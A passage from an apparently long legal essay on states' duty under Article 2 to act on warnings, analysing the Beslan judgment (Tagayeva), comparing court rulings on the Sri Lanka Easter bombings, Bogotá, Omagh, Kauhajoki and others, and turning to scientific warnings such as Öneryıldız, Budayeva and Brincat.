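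This argument worked against the Government in Strasbourg. A State is responsible under the Convention for its officials whatever their rank, as the applicants pointed out, and these officers belonged to the same Interior Ministry that had issued the warnings. By making the argument, the Government also conceded the central fact, that the police failures had let the group assemble, cross the border and take the school without much opposition.

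The judges did not expressly rule on who within the Russian system was to blame. They recorded the Government's position, then described failures that local officers could not have fixed alone. The local police were "not fully apprised" of the threat and had too few people to cover the roads, and no central body directed them.

The Government's best evidence was the report by the investigators' forensic experts, which found no offence by senior officials that had contributed to the outcome. The Government kept relying on the report after a Russian court had annulled it. But its section on the Beslan police listed the missing plan and instructions, and the Court cited that section against Russia. The experts had little reason to exaggerate these failings, since they had otherwise defended the authorities' conduct.

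Blaming the local police had left nobody accountable in the Russian courts. The negligence trial of Aydarov and two of his senior officers ended without a verdict in May 2007, after sixty-nine hearings, because the three accepted an amnesty for offences committed during counter-terrorism operations in the region. Angry victims ransacked the courtroom. The Malgobek police chiefs were acquitted that October. When bereaved families then sued the Interior Ministry and relied on the case against the Beslan officers, a district court replied that the case concerned another defendant, so the families could not make the ministry pay for the failures of its own police. An international court does not face that obstacle, because it deals only with the State.

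### Would better measures have stopped the attack?

The Court examined at length whether the State's weapons had contributed to deaths and injuries during the rescue, but it never asked whether better preventive measures would have changed the outcome. A critic could call this a serious gap. The attackers had machine guns and were ready to die, and they might have overrun a few armed police officers, shot their way through a better-manned checkpoint or switched to another school. Most of the deaths came two days later, when the siege ended in explosions, fire and the storming of the school. On this view, Russia may have been held responsible for deaths that no reasonable measure would have prevented.

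The Osman test concerns what measures "might have been expected" to achieve. Under a stricter rule, the families would have to prove what would have happened if the State had acted, which they cannot do because it did not act. A State that did almost nothing would then be in a stronger position than one that tried and narrowly failed, since the failed attempt would leave evidence of what was possible.

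The experts also argued, without claiming to know the result, that an adequate police response might have held the attackers off long enough for a significant number of people to escape. About a hundred people escaped even without one.

*Fault knowledge and risk within the framework of positive obligations*, an article on the Court's case-law, ends its discussion with how knowledge, causation and reasonableness intertwine. That helps to explain the silence in *Tagayeva*. A measure is reasonable partly because it is likely to affect the danger that officials know about, so deciding whether it is reasonable already involves some judgement about causation. The role of causation in these cases is still debated, and Stoyanova (2025), in *Causation*, devotes a chapter to why and how it should count towards a breach.

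Each of the Court's criticisms concerned a stage at which the authorities might have made a difference. They might have found the group at its camp or stopped it on the road, and some families might have stayed at home if warned. A failure that did not affect the risk, such as a badly kept file, should not be enough for a breach. The objection still limits what the finding proves. Russia failed to take steps that could have reduced the danger, but the judgment does not establish how many people those steps would have saved.

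### Are judges fit to assess counter-terrorism?

The other objection is that judges in Strasbourg lack the expertise for this kind of review. They were deciding more than twelve years after the attack, without the secret intelligence, and they were not responsible for allocating police resources. Hajiyev and Dedov made this argument about the rescue. They wrote that about 20,000 State agents had died in eight years of war in the region and that the attackers were experienced fighters, so it was "beyond the Court's competence" to assess whether lethal force had been necessary. In their view, no court should review security tactics unless there is objective and uncontroversial evidence that innocent people died through errors or negligence.

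Yet their example of negligence was the prevention finding in the same judgment. They were so wary of reviewing security operations that they would hardly have agreed with that finding if it had rested on second-guessing tactics. One reason for the difference may be that they thought the commanders at the school had almost no control over events, whereas the officials who received the August warnings had days in which to act and were not under fire.

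The Court took most of its standard from the Russian authorities' own orders and practice. The ministries had ordered the police to check vehicles, inform schools and prepare plans, and the patrol police had guarded the ceremony in other years. To find a breach, the judges mainly had to compare those orders and that practice with what happened, which is ordinary work for a court.

The objection has more force on resources. The Court did not count the schools in the districts concerned, estimate how many officers they needed or consider what other work the police would have had to drop. In *Osman* it had cautioned against reading the duty so as to place an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities, and it did not repeat the caution here. But Russia had people to send. The North Ossetian parliament's commission estimated that about 1,750 soldiers and police officers stood around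 the school during the siege. This makes it hard to argue that the ministry could spare only one unarmed officer, though it does not prove that the ministry could have covered every school and road beforehand. The Court could decide this case without detailed calculations, but judges would need them in a closer one, where a State had made a serious plan and lacked the staff to complete it.

### The duties that follow

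The Court did not turn its criticisms into a code. Six duties can be drawn from them, though some have firmer support than others.

1. Assess the threat. The Court criticised the lack of any body that could evaluate the danger. Somebody has to put reports from different offices together and revise the picture as new ones arrive. In August 2004 this would have meant reading the Ingush and North Ossetian papers side by side.
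2. Put one body in charge. The Court made this point twice and returned to it in its conclusion, so it has the firmest support. The body must be of high enough rank to direct the others. A local police chief could not have done the job, because the attackers prepared in one republic and struck in another. The Court left the form of the body to the State.
3. Allocate resources. A shortage at one police station does not excuse the State if nobody higher up has considered whether to send help. The Court did not say how much help would have been enough.
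4. Pass the warning on. Those who must act on it, such as local police and school heads, clearly have to receive it, and the ministries' own orders said so. The position of the public is less certain. The Court stressed that the families had no warning, but it did not hold that a State must always give one. There can be good reasons for silence: a public warning may expose an informant or send the attackers elsewhere. But a warning also costs little and lets people protect themselves, so a government that cannot guard everyone needs a good reason to withhold it. Parents in Beslan could at least have left their youngest children at home.
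5. Protect the likely targets. The Court expected a defence for the "vulnerable target group", which in this case meant the people at all the threatened schools. How much protection each school needs will depend on what the police are doing to stop the attackers before they arrive.
6. Check that officers carry out their orders. The Court expected "constant feedback" from the teams in the field, and the applicants complained that nobody had supervised the instructions sent out in August. Decree no. 500 had itself required hourly updates on each gathering. Had the ministry insisted on a report from Beslan at nine o'clock, it could have learnt that the officer on duty had no weapon and that her colleague had not arrived.

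## Other attacks that followed warnings

Before the Beslan attack, the authorities knew the area, the method, the type of target and the date. Few warnings are so detailed. Courts have also considered the warnings that preceded six other attacks, five with less information than at Beslan and one with more. The table ranks all seven attacks by how much officials knew beforehand.

| Attack | Most specific information | How long before | Result |
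|---|---|---|---|
| Sri Lanka, Easter 2019 | Attackers' names, suicide bombing, churches, and finally the date | 17 days; the date came the afternoon before | Supreme Court found against the former president and four officials |
| Palace of Justice, Bogotá, 1985 | The group, the building, and a date that passed quietly | Up to three months | Inter-American Court found a breach of the duty to prevent |
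| Beslan, 2004 | Area, method, type of target and date | 5 to 14 days | European Court found a breach of the operational duty |
| Crocus City Hall, near Moscow, 2024 | City, type of event and a 48-hour period | 15 days | No Convention ruling |
| Omagh, 1998 | A group about to "move something North" | 4 days | High Court found an arguable breach |
| Kauhajoki, Finland, 2008 | A man, his pistol and his videos, but no known plan | 1 day | European Court found a breach of a separate duty of diligence |
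| Toulouse and Montauban, 2012 | A man under suspicion, but no known plan | About 4 months | French State liable at first, then cleared on appeal |

The lower rows would move up if the ranking were based only on knowledge of the attacker. Police in Kauhajoki interviewed the killer before the attack, whereas nobody in the North Ossetian ministry could have named any member of the group in the forest.

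### Warnings that named the attackers or the building

On Easter Sunday, 21 April 2019, suicide bombers struck three churches and three hotels in Sri Lanka. More than 270 people died, according to UN News in *Sri Lanka must ensure compensation for victims of 2019 terrorist attacks* (2023). Seventeen days earlier, Nilantha Jayawardena, the director of the State Intelligence Service, had received a WhatsApp message from India about a planned suicide attack on important churches. The Supreme Court of Sri Lanka, in *Supreme Court Easter Sunday Attacks Judgement* (2023), traced what he and his colleagues did with the message.

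On 7 April Jayawardena wrote to Sisira Mendis, the chief of national intelligence. He named six likely attackers, beginning with Zahran Hashim, the leader of a local Islamist group. He gave four possible methods and identified the targets as churches and the Indian High Commission. The judges saw "specificity, exactitude and clarity" in the letter, although it gave no date beyond "shortly".

The judges did not accept Jayawardena's argument that the message was a mere "input", which he still had to turn into intelligence by establishing who the men were. His own service had sent the police chief 97 reports on Islamic State and radicalisation in three years, and its lists of radicalised people already included Zahran and two of the others named. There had long been an open warrant for Zahran, and on 9 April Jayawardena told the police chief in writing where Zahran was hiding. Earlier files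 can therefore make a short message more specific than its words, much as the earlier hostage-takings did for the telexes before Beslan. Jayawardena also said in his affidavit that he had checked his sources and judged the information "probably true". He thereby conceded that officials had taken the threat seriously, a point that Russia's own orders had proved in Tagayeva.

Even so, hardly anyone acted. At the weekly intelligence meeting on 9 April, no one told the heads of the armed forces and the police about the message. The police chief forwarded the letters to four senior officers, but not to the head of police in the Eastern Province, where Zahran was hiding and where his group set off a test bomb on 16 April. There was no weekly meeting that day, and the National Security Council did not meet between the first message and the attack. At 4.12 p.m. on 20 April the Indian source wrote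 again about the test bomb, then warned that the attack would come on or before the next day at eight places, including a church and a hotel. Jayawardena telephoned and texted colleagues through the evening but, like the police chief, left out the Eastern Province. The bomb at Zion Church there killed 31 people, most of them children.

The most original part of the ruling concerns Maithripala Sirisena, who was both president and minister of defence. Nobody told him of the message, even at a meeting on 8 April attended by Jayawardena and several police chiefs. Sirisena and Jayawardena both argued that the intelligence director had no duty to report to the president. The judges held that a minister must set up a system through which such information reaches him, and that he cannot excuse himself by saying his officials did not tell him. This question hardly arises in Strasbourg, because the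 State answers for what any of its officials know. The Sri Lankan judges had to decide who would pay, so they had to connect the warning to particular people.

Sri Lanka's Supreme Court ordered former president Sirisena to pay 100 million rupees. According to Sri Lanka Brief's *Easter Sunday attacks in Sri Lanka*, Jayawardena and the police chief, Pujith Jayasundara, had to pay 75 million each, the defence secretary 50 million and Mendis 10 million. In July 2024 the court gave Sirisena until 30 August to compensate the victims, according to local media cited in JURIST's *Sri Lanka Supreme Court orders timely compensation from former president Sirisena* (2024). By contrast, the Russian courts held no official accountable for failing to prevent the Beslan attack.

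The judges also went further than the Strasbourg court on causation, stating that the bombings would not have happened if the officials had done their duty. That is plausible, since the police could have arrested a wanted man whose hiding place they knew, but the judges did not show how many of the bombers an arrest would have stopped. They were not interpreting Article 2, because the petitioners relied on Sri Lanka's constitutional rights to equal protection of the law and to freedom of worship.

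The closest parallel to *Tagayeva* comes from Colombia. On 6 November 1985 the guerrilla group M-19 seized the Palace of Justice in Bogotá, the seat of the Supreme Court and of the Council of State, the highest administrative court. The army took 27 hours to recapture it, and about 100 people died, according to *Rodríguez Vera y otros (Palacio de Justicia)* by CEJIL, a human rights organisation that brings cases in the Americas. In *Case of Rodríguez Vera et al. v. Colombia* (2014), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights dealt mainly with people who had left the building alive in army custody and then disappeared, but it devoted one chapter to whether Colombia should have prevented the siege.

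The Inter-American Court's test closely resembles the *Osman* test, and the court cited *Osman* in applying it, but the test expressly covers a danger to a "group of individuals". This removes some of the difficulty that the words "identified individuals" caused in the Beslan case. In the Inter-American case, the threats had been aimed at senior judges, but the fifteen victims in this part of the case were eight cafeteria workers, six visitors and an auxiliary justice. The court treated everyone in the building as exposed to the same danger.

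Colombia knew of the danger from many sources. From the middle of 1985, judges received death threats meant to influence their decisions on an extradition treaty with the United States. From August, messages to army units, the police and the security service mentioned a planned attack on the Palace. In September the police drew up a plan to defend the buildings around it. On 16 October the defence minister told Congress of an anonymous message that M-19 would take the Palace the next day, and newspapers soon reported it. As with Beslan, the State's plans and precautions showed that it had taken the danger seriously.

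No attack came on 17 October. Police kept an emergency guard of an officer, a sergeant and 20 constables at the Palace. On 23 October M-19 announced on the radio that it would soon surprise the whole world, but police withdrew the emergency guard on 4 November, leaving a few private guards, and M-19 attacked two days later.

The case adds a rule about warnings whose date has passed. The Inter-American Court required authorities to analyse carefully why they first gave protection, and what the circumstances are when they lift it, before they conclude that a danger has ended. Colombia replied that the guard had been there for a visit by the French president, and that the president of the Supreme Court had asked the police to remove it. The judges found no proof of this request, which the Supreme Court had denied, and held that the protection could not in any case depend on one man's wishes.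 The threat came from the work of the courts and had nothing to do with the visit.

Colombia also argued that M-19 would have taken the building even with the guard in place. The judges replied that the duty to prevent is one of means and not of results, so a State that drops reasonable precautions is in breach "regardless of whether the attack would have occurred". The European Court, which did not discuss causation, seems to have assumed the same. Still, Colombia's breach was easier to establish than Russia's, because the police had decided what protection the building needed and then removed it.

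### Omagh: a precise warning that had nothing to do with the attack

The Omagh bombing shows that even a very specific warning can be of little use. UK Human Rights Blog's *Omagh revisited* (2021) records that a car bomb killed 29 people and two unborn children in the Northern Irish town on 15 August 1998. The Real IRA, a republican group opposed to the peace process, later claimed responsibility. Michael Gallagher, whose son was killed, challenged the British Government's refusal in 2013 to hold a public inquiry into whether the State could have prevented the bombing.

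Mr Justice Horner asked only whether there was a plausible argument that the authorities had a real prospect of stopping the bomb, because such an argument would oblige the State to investigate. He did not have to decide whether there had been a breach. Gallagher put forward ten grounds and the judge accepted four, according to the court's summary, *Court Delivers Omagh Bombing Judgment* (Judicial Communications Office, 2021).

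The most detailed warning was among those the judge rejected. On 4 August an anonymous caller told a detective in Omagh that two men were arranging to bring four rifles and two rocket launchers over the border for another republican group, the Continuity IRA. The caller said the weapons would be taken to an address two or three miles from Omagh and used against the police on 15 August, the day of the bombing. The police intelligence branch concluded that the caller wanted to draw surveillance to the border so that it would catch fuel smugglers. The judge found that officers had assessed the call fairly, and that the match of date and place was "a tragic coincidence".

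Unlike *Tagayeva*, his reasoning covers a situation in which the authorities had dismissed a warning. Applying Article 2, he accepted the dismissal, at least for the purpose of deciding what needed investigation. He also relied on the mismatch between the threat and the victims. The caller had spoken of an attack on police officers, and the proper response would have been to protect police stations and keep officers off the streets, not to stop cars. The finding is weakened by the unexplained disappearance, by 2001, of the "threat book" in which Omagh police should have recorded the call.

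He treated other precise-looking clues the same way. An agent working for the FBI and MI5, the British security service, had named Omagh as a possible target in an email that April, but the agent was guessing about a different group. Irish police had told police in Northern Ireland about the theft of the red Vauxhall Cavalier that later carried the bomb. The car was one of 125 stolen vehicles that the two forces reported to each other over about three days, and nobody had linked its theft to terrorism.

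The four grounds that the judge accepted were much vaguer about the attack. One concerned Kevin Fulton, a former British agent, who heard on 11 August that the Real IRA was about to "move something North over the next few days". He never claimed to know that the target was Omagh. The Government called him "irredeemably unreliable", but others had earlier rated him trustworthy. The other three concerned surveillance, mobile telephones and the sharing of intelligence. The bombers had used a mobile phone that was also linked to a bombing at Banbridge two weeks earlier. After Omagh, investigators analysed records of which masts such phones had connected to, and the results helped to win a civil claim against some of those responsible. Nobody had done this analysis after the earlier bombs of 1998, and the Government did not explain why.

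The judge thought it arguable that the authorities could have identified the bombers from their earlier attacks and disrupted them with arrests and searches. Judges Hajiyev and Dedov took a similar view of Beslan, that good information about the attackers can make up for not knowing the target. The judge's view also relies on the "ought to have known" part of the Osman test, because the crucial information was in records that nobody had examined.

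In 2014, however, the Police Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the police, found no intelligence that could have prevented the bombing if the police had acted on it. The judge accepted that intelligence officers had behaved reasonably under the legal restrictions as they understood them, so any failure may have been a failure of policy. He also recognised that a crackdown in the summer of 1998 could have exposed an informant or provoked a return to open conflict, at a time when the year's earlier bombs had killed nobody.

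He declined to order a public inquiry and left the form of the investigation to the Government. In February 2023 the Government announced a statutory inquiry into whether the British authorities could reasonably have prevented the bombing. The inquiry, chaired by the Scottish judge Lord Turnbull, heard from bereaved families and survivors early in 2025.

### Known attackers without a known plan

In the two remaining European cases, officials knew of the attacker but had no warning of an attack. Mohamed Merah shot dead three soldiers in Toulouse and Montauban in March 2012, and then a teacher and three children at a Jewish school in Toulouse. French domestic intelligence had watched him in 2011 and interviewed him after he travelled to Afghanistan and Pakistan, but ended the surveillance that November. In 2016 the administrative court in Nîmes held the State partly liable to the family of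 one of the soldiers, Abel Chennouf, because ending the surveillance had deprived him of a chance of survival.

An appeal court in Marseille reversed that ruling in 2017, and the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, confirmed the reversal in 2018. Both courts held that the State is liable for failures in the surveillance of suspects only if it commits a "gross fault", and both found none. The threshold is high because intelligence services must decide which of many suspects to watch, using uncertain evidence, and most of those they stop watching never kill anyone.

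The Finnish case concerned a much smaller decision, whether to take away a student's licensed pistol. Police had seen videos that he had posted of himself shooting. An officer interviewed him and let him keep the pistol. The next day, 23 September 2008, he killed nine fellow students and a teacher at a vocational college in Kauhajoki, and then himself.

In *Kotilainen and Others v. Finland* (2020) the European Court found a breach because the police had not seized the gunman's pistol before he attacked the college. It held that States have a special duty of diligence in controlling who may have firearms, because firearms are inherently dangerous. There were enough doubts about the man's fitness to own a gun, Finnish law allowed the police to take it as a precaution, and doing so would have interfered very little with anyone's rights. The Court did not find a breach under the Osman test, because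 the police had no information pointing to a real and immediate risk to identifiable people. The gunman had threatened nobody, and nothing the police knew indicated an attack on the college.

This lower duty of diligence requires officials to notice that a person may be unsafe with a weapon the State has allowed him to own, and to take it away until the doubt is resolved, even if they cannot foresee the killing. It falls between the regulatory duty, which would apply even without a suspicious owner, and the operational duty, which officials had too little information to trigger. How far it extends beyond guns is uncertain. The Court's reasoning depends on a dangerous object that the State licenses and can easily remove, so it would not have helped the families of Merah's victims much, because he had obtained his weapons illegally.

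### A public warning from another government

On 7 March 2024 the United States embassy in Moscow said on its website that it was monitoring reports that extremists had imminent plans to attack large gatherings in the city, including concerts. The embassy told American citizens to avoid crowds for the next 48 hours. American officials later said they had also informed the Russian authorities. On 19 March President Putin publicly dismissed Western warnings of this kind as an attempt to intimidate Russian society. Three days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert in Crocus City Hall, just outside Moscow.

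The European Court of Human Rights will not rule on this attack, because Russia had ceased to be a party to the Convention in September 2022. The facts are still useful because a public alert changes what has to be proved. In the other cases, most of the dispute was about which official had received which message, but a government cannot deny receiving a warning that anyone could read online and that its president discussed.

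Putin's remarks suggest that he did not believe the warning. Under the Osman test, the question would then be whether it was reasonable to dismiss it. Omagh suggests that judges would want evidence of a real assessment, such as the one the police made of the anonymous call. Poor relations with the country that sends a warning can be a reason to check it carefully, but hardly a reason not to check it at all.

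The alert was also less detailed than the Beslan papers. It covered anyone who might attend a concert or other large event in a city of some thirteen million, and its 48 hours ended nearly two weeks before the attack. Colombia's experience shows that the danger can continue after the given date, so the Russian authorities would have needed a reason to relax on 10 March. But it is hard to say what protection the alert alone required. The authorities could have warned the organisers of large concerts and checked their security, but they could not feasibly have guarded every crowd for weeks. Any private message from the American side may have contained more detail, and a court would need to see it.

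### What explains the outcomes

The courts found failures in the three cases in which officials knew most about the attack, so specificity matters. Among the other cases, how specific the warning was predicts little about the outcome. Finland lost the Kauhajoki case although police had no warning of an attack, while France won a case in which its services also knew of the man but not of any plan. In Omagh the judge dismissed a warning that gave the date and accepted one that did not mention a town.

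Part of the explanation is how easy the missed precaution was. In Kauhajoki, police could have collected one pistol from a man they were already interviewing. In Bogotá, the authorities could have left 22 officers where they were. In Sri Lanka, police could have arrested a man for whom they already had a warrant. These steps were lawful and easy. Continuing to watch Merah, by contrast, would have occupied staff indefinitely and left fewer to watch other suspects, and a crackdown before Omagh might have endangered the peace process. The easier a precaution is, the less information judges seem to need before they expect it. No court has stated this as a general rule, but it is consistent with the Osman test's standard of reasonable effort.

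Control over the attacker only partly explains when States were held liable. In *Kotilainen*, the State's control over the weapon mattered. Finland had licensed the gun, and the police could have seized it quickly. The French services had contact with Merah and knew about him, but this did not make the State liable.

The legal standard mattered most where the authorities had little information. In France, the Nîmes court and the higher courts reached opposite results on the same surveillance file, largely because the higher courts required a gross fault. Finland would have won if the Osman test had been the only one available. The Omagh ruling looks favourable to the families partly because they had to show only an arguable case. By contrast, the Sri Lankan and Colombian governments would probably have lost under any of these standards except perhaps the French one, and the Sri Lankan record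 could well support a finding of gross fault too.

Specificity therefore seems to determine only which measures a court can fairly expect, a narrower role than the phrase "sufficiently specific information" suggests. If officials know the building, they can guard it. If they know only the attackers, they can arrest or search them. If they know neither, they can do little except keep dangerous objects out of unsafe hands, which is what the duty in *Kotilainen* concerns.

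These comparisons are limited because they cover only seven attacks, all of which were carried out, and involve several bodies of law. Authorities receive many warnings that come to nothing, and those rarely reach a court, so the judgments are little help in estimating how often officials are right to do nothing. The Omagh call is valuable because it is one of the few mistaken warnings that a judge has examined in detail.

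### Later use of Tagayeva in Strasbourg

There is little sign that the Beslan finding has led to a line of similar judgments. In its guide to case-law on terrorism, the European Court of Human Rights (2025) traces the duty to protect the public from terrorists back to *Dujardin and Others v. France*, a 1991 decision of the former European Commission of Human Rights, and then through *Osman* to *Tagayeva*. The only later judgment in that part of the guide is *Ribcheva and Others v. Bulgaria* (2021), which extends the duty to protecting the State's own agents, including special police squads on dangerous operations. It does not concern a warning to the public.

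The Court's Registry, its administrative staff, wrote the guide, which does not bind the judges. The guide covers leading and recent cases, so it may omit minor ones, but a second finding that a State had ignored intelligence about a terrorist attack on civilians would be important enough to include. Apart from *Avsanova*, which concerned the same attack, *Tagayeva* appears to be the only judgment with such a finding.

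The guide's summary could also make the case seem broader than it was. It says the duty may require "general protection to society" and does not mention "sufficiently specific information". A lawyer relying on a vague warning might quote that summary, but the judges' reasoning depended on the place, the date and the type of target.

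## Scientific and expert warnings as proof of what a State knew

The warnings before those attacks came mostly from intelligence services, police officers and informants. Scientists and engineers usually warn about physical dangers rather than attackers, and usually in documents that officials can read without a security clearance. The European Court of Human Rights has accepted such material as proof that a State knew of a threat to life. Its leading judgment is *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), about an explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul. Later judgments concern mudslides (*Budayeva and Others v. Russia*, 2008), asbestos (*Brincat and Others v. Malta*, 2014), an earthquake (*M. Özel and Others v. Turkey*, 2015), climate change (*Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland*, 2024) and toxic waste (*Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy*, 2025).

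| Judgment | Warning and author | Who had it | Time before the harm | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Öneryıldız | Report by court-appointed experts that methane could explode | Four councils, the governor, the Prime Minister's Environment Office | Nearly 2 years | Real and immediate risk that the authorities knew or ought to have known of | Breach of Article 2 |
| Budayeva | Warnings from a research institute and a district head about a broken dam | The republic's president, prime minister and disaster ministry | From 10 months to 11 days | Imminent and clearly identifiable natural hazard | Breach of Article 2 |
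| Brincat | Hundreds of medical publications | No particular addressee | Over 30 years | Dangers that the government knew or ought to have known of | Breach of Article 2 for one death, of Article 8 for other workers |
| M. Özel | A map of seismic regions | Local planning and building authorities | No date possible | Duty to limit the damage | Complaint about prevention too late; breach of the duty to investigate |
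| KlimaSeniorinnen | Reports of the UN climate panel | Governments | Harm under way and decades ahead | Adequate regulation of emissions | Breach of Article 8 |
| Cannavacciuolo | Official inquiries and health studies | Italian authorities | Many years | Serious, genuine and ascertainable risk to life | Breach of Article 2 |

Article 8 of the Convention protects private and family life. The Court also applies it to serious environmental and health risks, where the duties it imposes largely overlap with those under Article 2.

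### Actual and constructive knowledge

The Osman test covers risks that the authorities "knew or ought to have known" about, which means actual or constructive knowledge. A State has actual knowledge when the information has reached an official or a public body, which a letter with a date of receipt will usually prove. It has constructive knowledge when nobody can show that the information arrived, but competent officials doing their work would have had it. The legal scholar Vladislava Stoyanova calls constructive knowledge "putative".

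To find constructive knowledge, judges have to decide that the information was available and that some official had a duty to look for it. The State can be in breach even if every official concerned was honestly unaware of the danger. The finding includes a judgement about how officials ought to behave, which evidence alone cannot settle.

Stoyanova points out that knowledge, causation and reasonableness intertwine. How much a State must have known from scientific warnings therefore depends on what the applicants say it should have done. For example, officials who are to install a pipe to vent gas need to know that gas is building up, but not the day it will explode.

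### A report on methane at a rubbish tip

The rubbish tip at Ümraniye, a district of Istanbul, came into use in the early 1970s, when the nearest built-up area was about 3.5 kilometres away. People then built homes around it without permission, and by 1991 some of the homes were fifty metres from the refuse. In April of that year Ümraniye District Council, which was preparing to sue the city council and the three other districts that used the tip, asked a court to appoint experts.

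The experts, one of them a professor of environmental engineering, reported on 7 May 1991 that decomposing waste gives off methane, which can explode when mixed with air in a certain proportion, and that the tip had nothing to prevent an explosion. "May God preserve us," they added, because the damage could be very substantial with homes so near. The four councils concerned had the report by 27 May. The governor of Istanbul and the Prime Minister's Environment Office had it by the middle of June, and the Office urged the governor and the councils to bring the tip into line with the safety regulations.

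The city council asked a court to set the report aside, and in November 1992 it opposed an attempt by the mayor of Ümraniye to have the tip closed. On 28 April 1993 the methane exploded. Refuse slid onto about ten homes and killed 39 people, nine of them relatives of Maşallah Öneryıldız, who brought the case.

Turkey argued that the report had caused a dispute between councils and had never counted as evidence in Turkish law. This had some plausibility, since one council had obtained the report to use against the others. But the Court saw the councils' challenges to the report as a conflict between authorities, or as delaying tactics, and noted that their lawyers had never pursued them. No court had declared the report invalid, and every later investigation confirmed it. Those investigations took place after the explosion, so they cannot show what anyone knew in 1991, only that the experts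 were right. This made it harder for Turkey to claim that officials had good reason to doubt them.

Turkey also argued that the danger had not been immediate, and that States should deal with problems like this through general policy. The Court's answer is the most important part of the judgment for undated warnings. It held that neither the reality nor the immediacy of the danger was in dispute. The risk of an explosion had existed long before the experts described it, and could only increase while the tip went on working in the same way. The risk in Beslan was immediate because officials expected an attack on a particular day, whereas the risk at Ümraniye was immediate because the explosion could have happened on any day, although almost two years passed before it did. Judges Türmen and Maruste accepted in their *Partly Dissenting Opinion* (2002), when a Chamber first decided the case,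 that the experts had found a "real and immediate danger".

Both kinds of knowledge appear in the judgment. The Court held that the departments that ran and supervised the tip could not have been unaware of the danger from methane, particularly as there were specific regulations about it. That inference does not depend on the experts. Other authorities knew at the latest when they received the report. The Court used the phrase "knew or ought to have known" for the Turkish authorities at several levels, without separating those that knew from those that ought to have known.

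Turkey should have installed a system to extract the gas. If installed in time, it could have been effective without taking an excessive share of the State's resources, and Turkish regulations already required one. The Court did not accept the Government's claim that the alternative was to move thousands of people and a whole waste site overnight. It also rejected the suggestion that the residents were to blame for living there illegally, because the authorities had left Öneryıldız undisturbed for five years while collecting council tax from him and charging him for public services.

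### Warnings about a broken dam

Tyrnauz is a town of about 25,000 people near Mount Elbrus, in the Russian republic of Kabardino-Balkaria. Mudslides come down the Gerhozhansu river almost every summer. On 20 August 1999 one wrecked a dam that the authorities had put into operation earlier that year to hold back mud above the town.

Ten days later the director of the Mountain Institute, a State agency that monitored high-altitude hazards, wrote to the president of the republic asking for repairs and for radio posts in the upper valley that could warn the town. In January 2000 the institute told the republic's prime minister that rebuilding the dam did not seem feasible, so observation posts were the way to avoid casualties. It offered to staff and equip them around the clock from 15 June to 15 September and asked for 100,000 roubles for supplies and transport. In March the head of the district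 administration wrote to the prime minister about possible record losses and probable casualties. On 7 July the institute's staff repeated their request at the republic's Ministry for Disaster Relief.

Nobody set up the posts. At 11 p.m. on 18 July mud flooded part of the town. People spent the night on the mountainside and went home in the morning, when the mud level had dropped and the electricity was back on. One woman testified that police had told her residents could return to their flats. At 1 p.m. that day a stronger mudslide destroyed the dam, carried its wreckage into the town and brought down part of a nine-storey block of flats. Vladimir Budayev died there after staying behind to help his parents-in-law escape. The official death toll was eight.

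Russia called the disaster an act of God, and its own courts had agreed. A district court found that nobody could have predicted or stopped the mudslide, because the dam could hold back 500 cubic metres a second and the actual flow had been 2,000. The Court did not need to decide whether a mudslide of that size was foreseeable. It was enough that officials knew that mudslides came nearly every year and that, with the defences in ruins, one of any size could be devastating for the town.

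The Court applied a more lenient test to natural hazards than to dangerous industry, allowing States more freedom in emergency relief because the weather is beyond human control. The duty to protect life applies insofar as the facts point to an imminent and "clearly identifiable" hazard, especially a recurring one that affects a distinct area where people live. The hazard at Tyrnauz fitted this description in every respect. The judges found that it had been clear what work was necessary and when, and Russia did not explain why it had done none of it.

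The institute had requested only 100,000 roubles, a little over twice the maximum of 45,000 that the republic offered after the disaster for a single lost flat. In 2001 officials set up observation posts, and a federal expert on disasters told a newspaper that even powerful mudslides would no longer kill people. The expert's ministry had a reason to reassure the public, but the Court fairly inferred from the spending that followed that Russia could have acted earlier.

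The case also shows that an official denial carries little weight against a dated letter. In December 2000 the district administration stated in writing that it had received no warning of a mudslide in the previous two years, but its own head had sent such a warning to the prime minister nine months earlier.

### Asbestos and the published literature

Unlike the applicants in the Turkish and Russian cases, the workers in the asbestos case could not produce a document and name its recipients. They had repaired ships for Malta Drydocks, a State-owned company, and their work included breaking up and replacing asbestos insulation. One of them, Mr Attard, left in 1974 and died in 2006 of mesothelioma, a rare cancer associated with asbestos. To show a breach of Article 2, his family had to prove that in the early 1970s Malta knew, or ought to have known, of the danger.

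The Maltese Government replied that the world had recognised the danger of asbestos only in the late 1970s. The International Labour Organization, the UN agency that sets labour standards, adopted its asbestos convention in 1986, and Malta passed what it described as its first protective rules in 1987.

The Court refused to treat the date of a treaty as the date when a State learned of the danger. International standards follow years of preparation and bargaining, and commercial interests had made it hard for governments to acknowledge the harm asbestos does. Only 35 countries had ratified the 1986 convention by the time of the judgment, but that did not mean the danger was still unknown. The judges looked to other evidence of what the State knew, above all "objective scientific research".

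The applicants had submitted a 24-page list of publications on the hazards of asbestos. The Court noted that it contained hundreds of works from 1930 onwards, many of them in reputable British medical journals. Such a list proves only that a danger was discoverable, so the Court then connected the articles to particular people in Malta. Medical training there followed the British system, and many Maltese doctors continued their studies in Britain. Maltese law also required the Superintendent of Public Health to keep up with such developments and advise the Government. The Court considered it "inconceivable" that the country's highest medical authorities had no access to any of this work.

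This is a clear example of constructive knowledge. The Court named no official who had read any of the articles. It relied on the literature, on a channel through which that literature would normally reach Malta, and on a person whose job was to read it. It also took into account that the Government had produced no statement from a medical expert that Maltese doctors were unaware of the findings in the 1970s, and had pointed to no obstacle to reading them. A State can therefore rebut the presumption, but it has to bring evidence. In 1989 a Maltese court had held the shipyard liable for the death of another worker ten years earlier, which supported the same conclusion about what the authorities should have known.

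The Court's method is open to some doubt because the applicants chose the publications on the list, and the Court did not discuss any individual study or ask how strongly medical opinion had agreed by 1970. In a field where researchers were still divided, anyone could compile a long list for either side. Here, the applicants said that scientists had conclusively linked asbestos with mesothelioma by the early 1960s, and Malta did not seriously contest the science, only its own access to it. The judgment is therefore good authority on established findings but much weaker authority on disputed claims.

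### Dangers without a date

On 17 August 1999 an earthquake struck north-western Turkey, and apartment buildings collapsed in the town of Çınarcık. The families of some of the dead complained that the municipality had let developers put up blocks of five or more storeys in an earthquake-prone area and had failed to inspect them. Nobody can predict when an earthquake will strike, but the town had a classification on a map of seismic regions, according to Nowicki's (2016) Polish summary, *Özel i inni przeciwko Turcji*.

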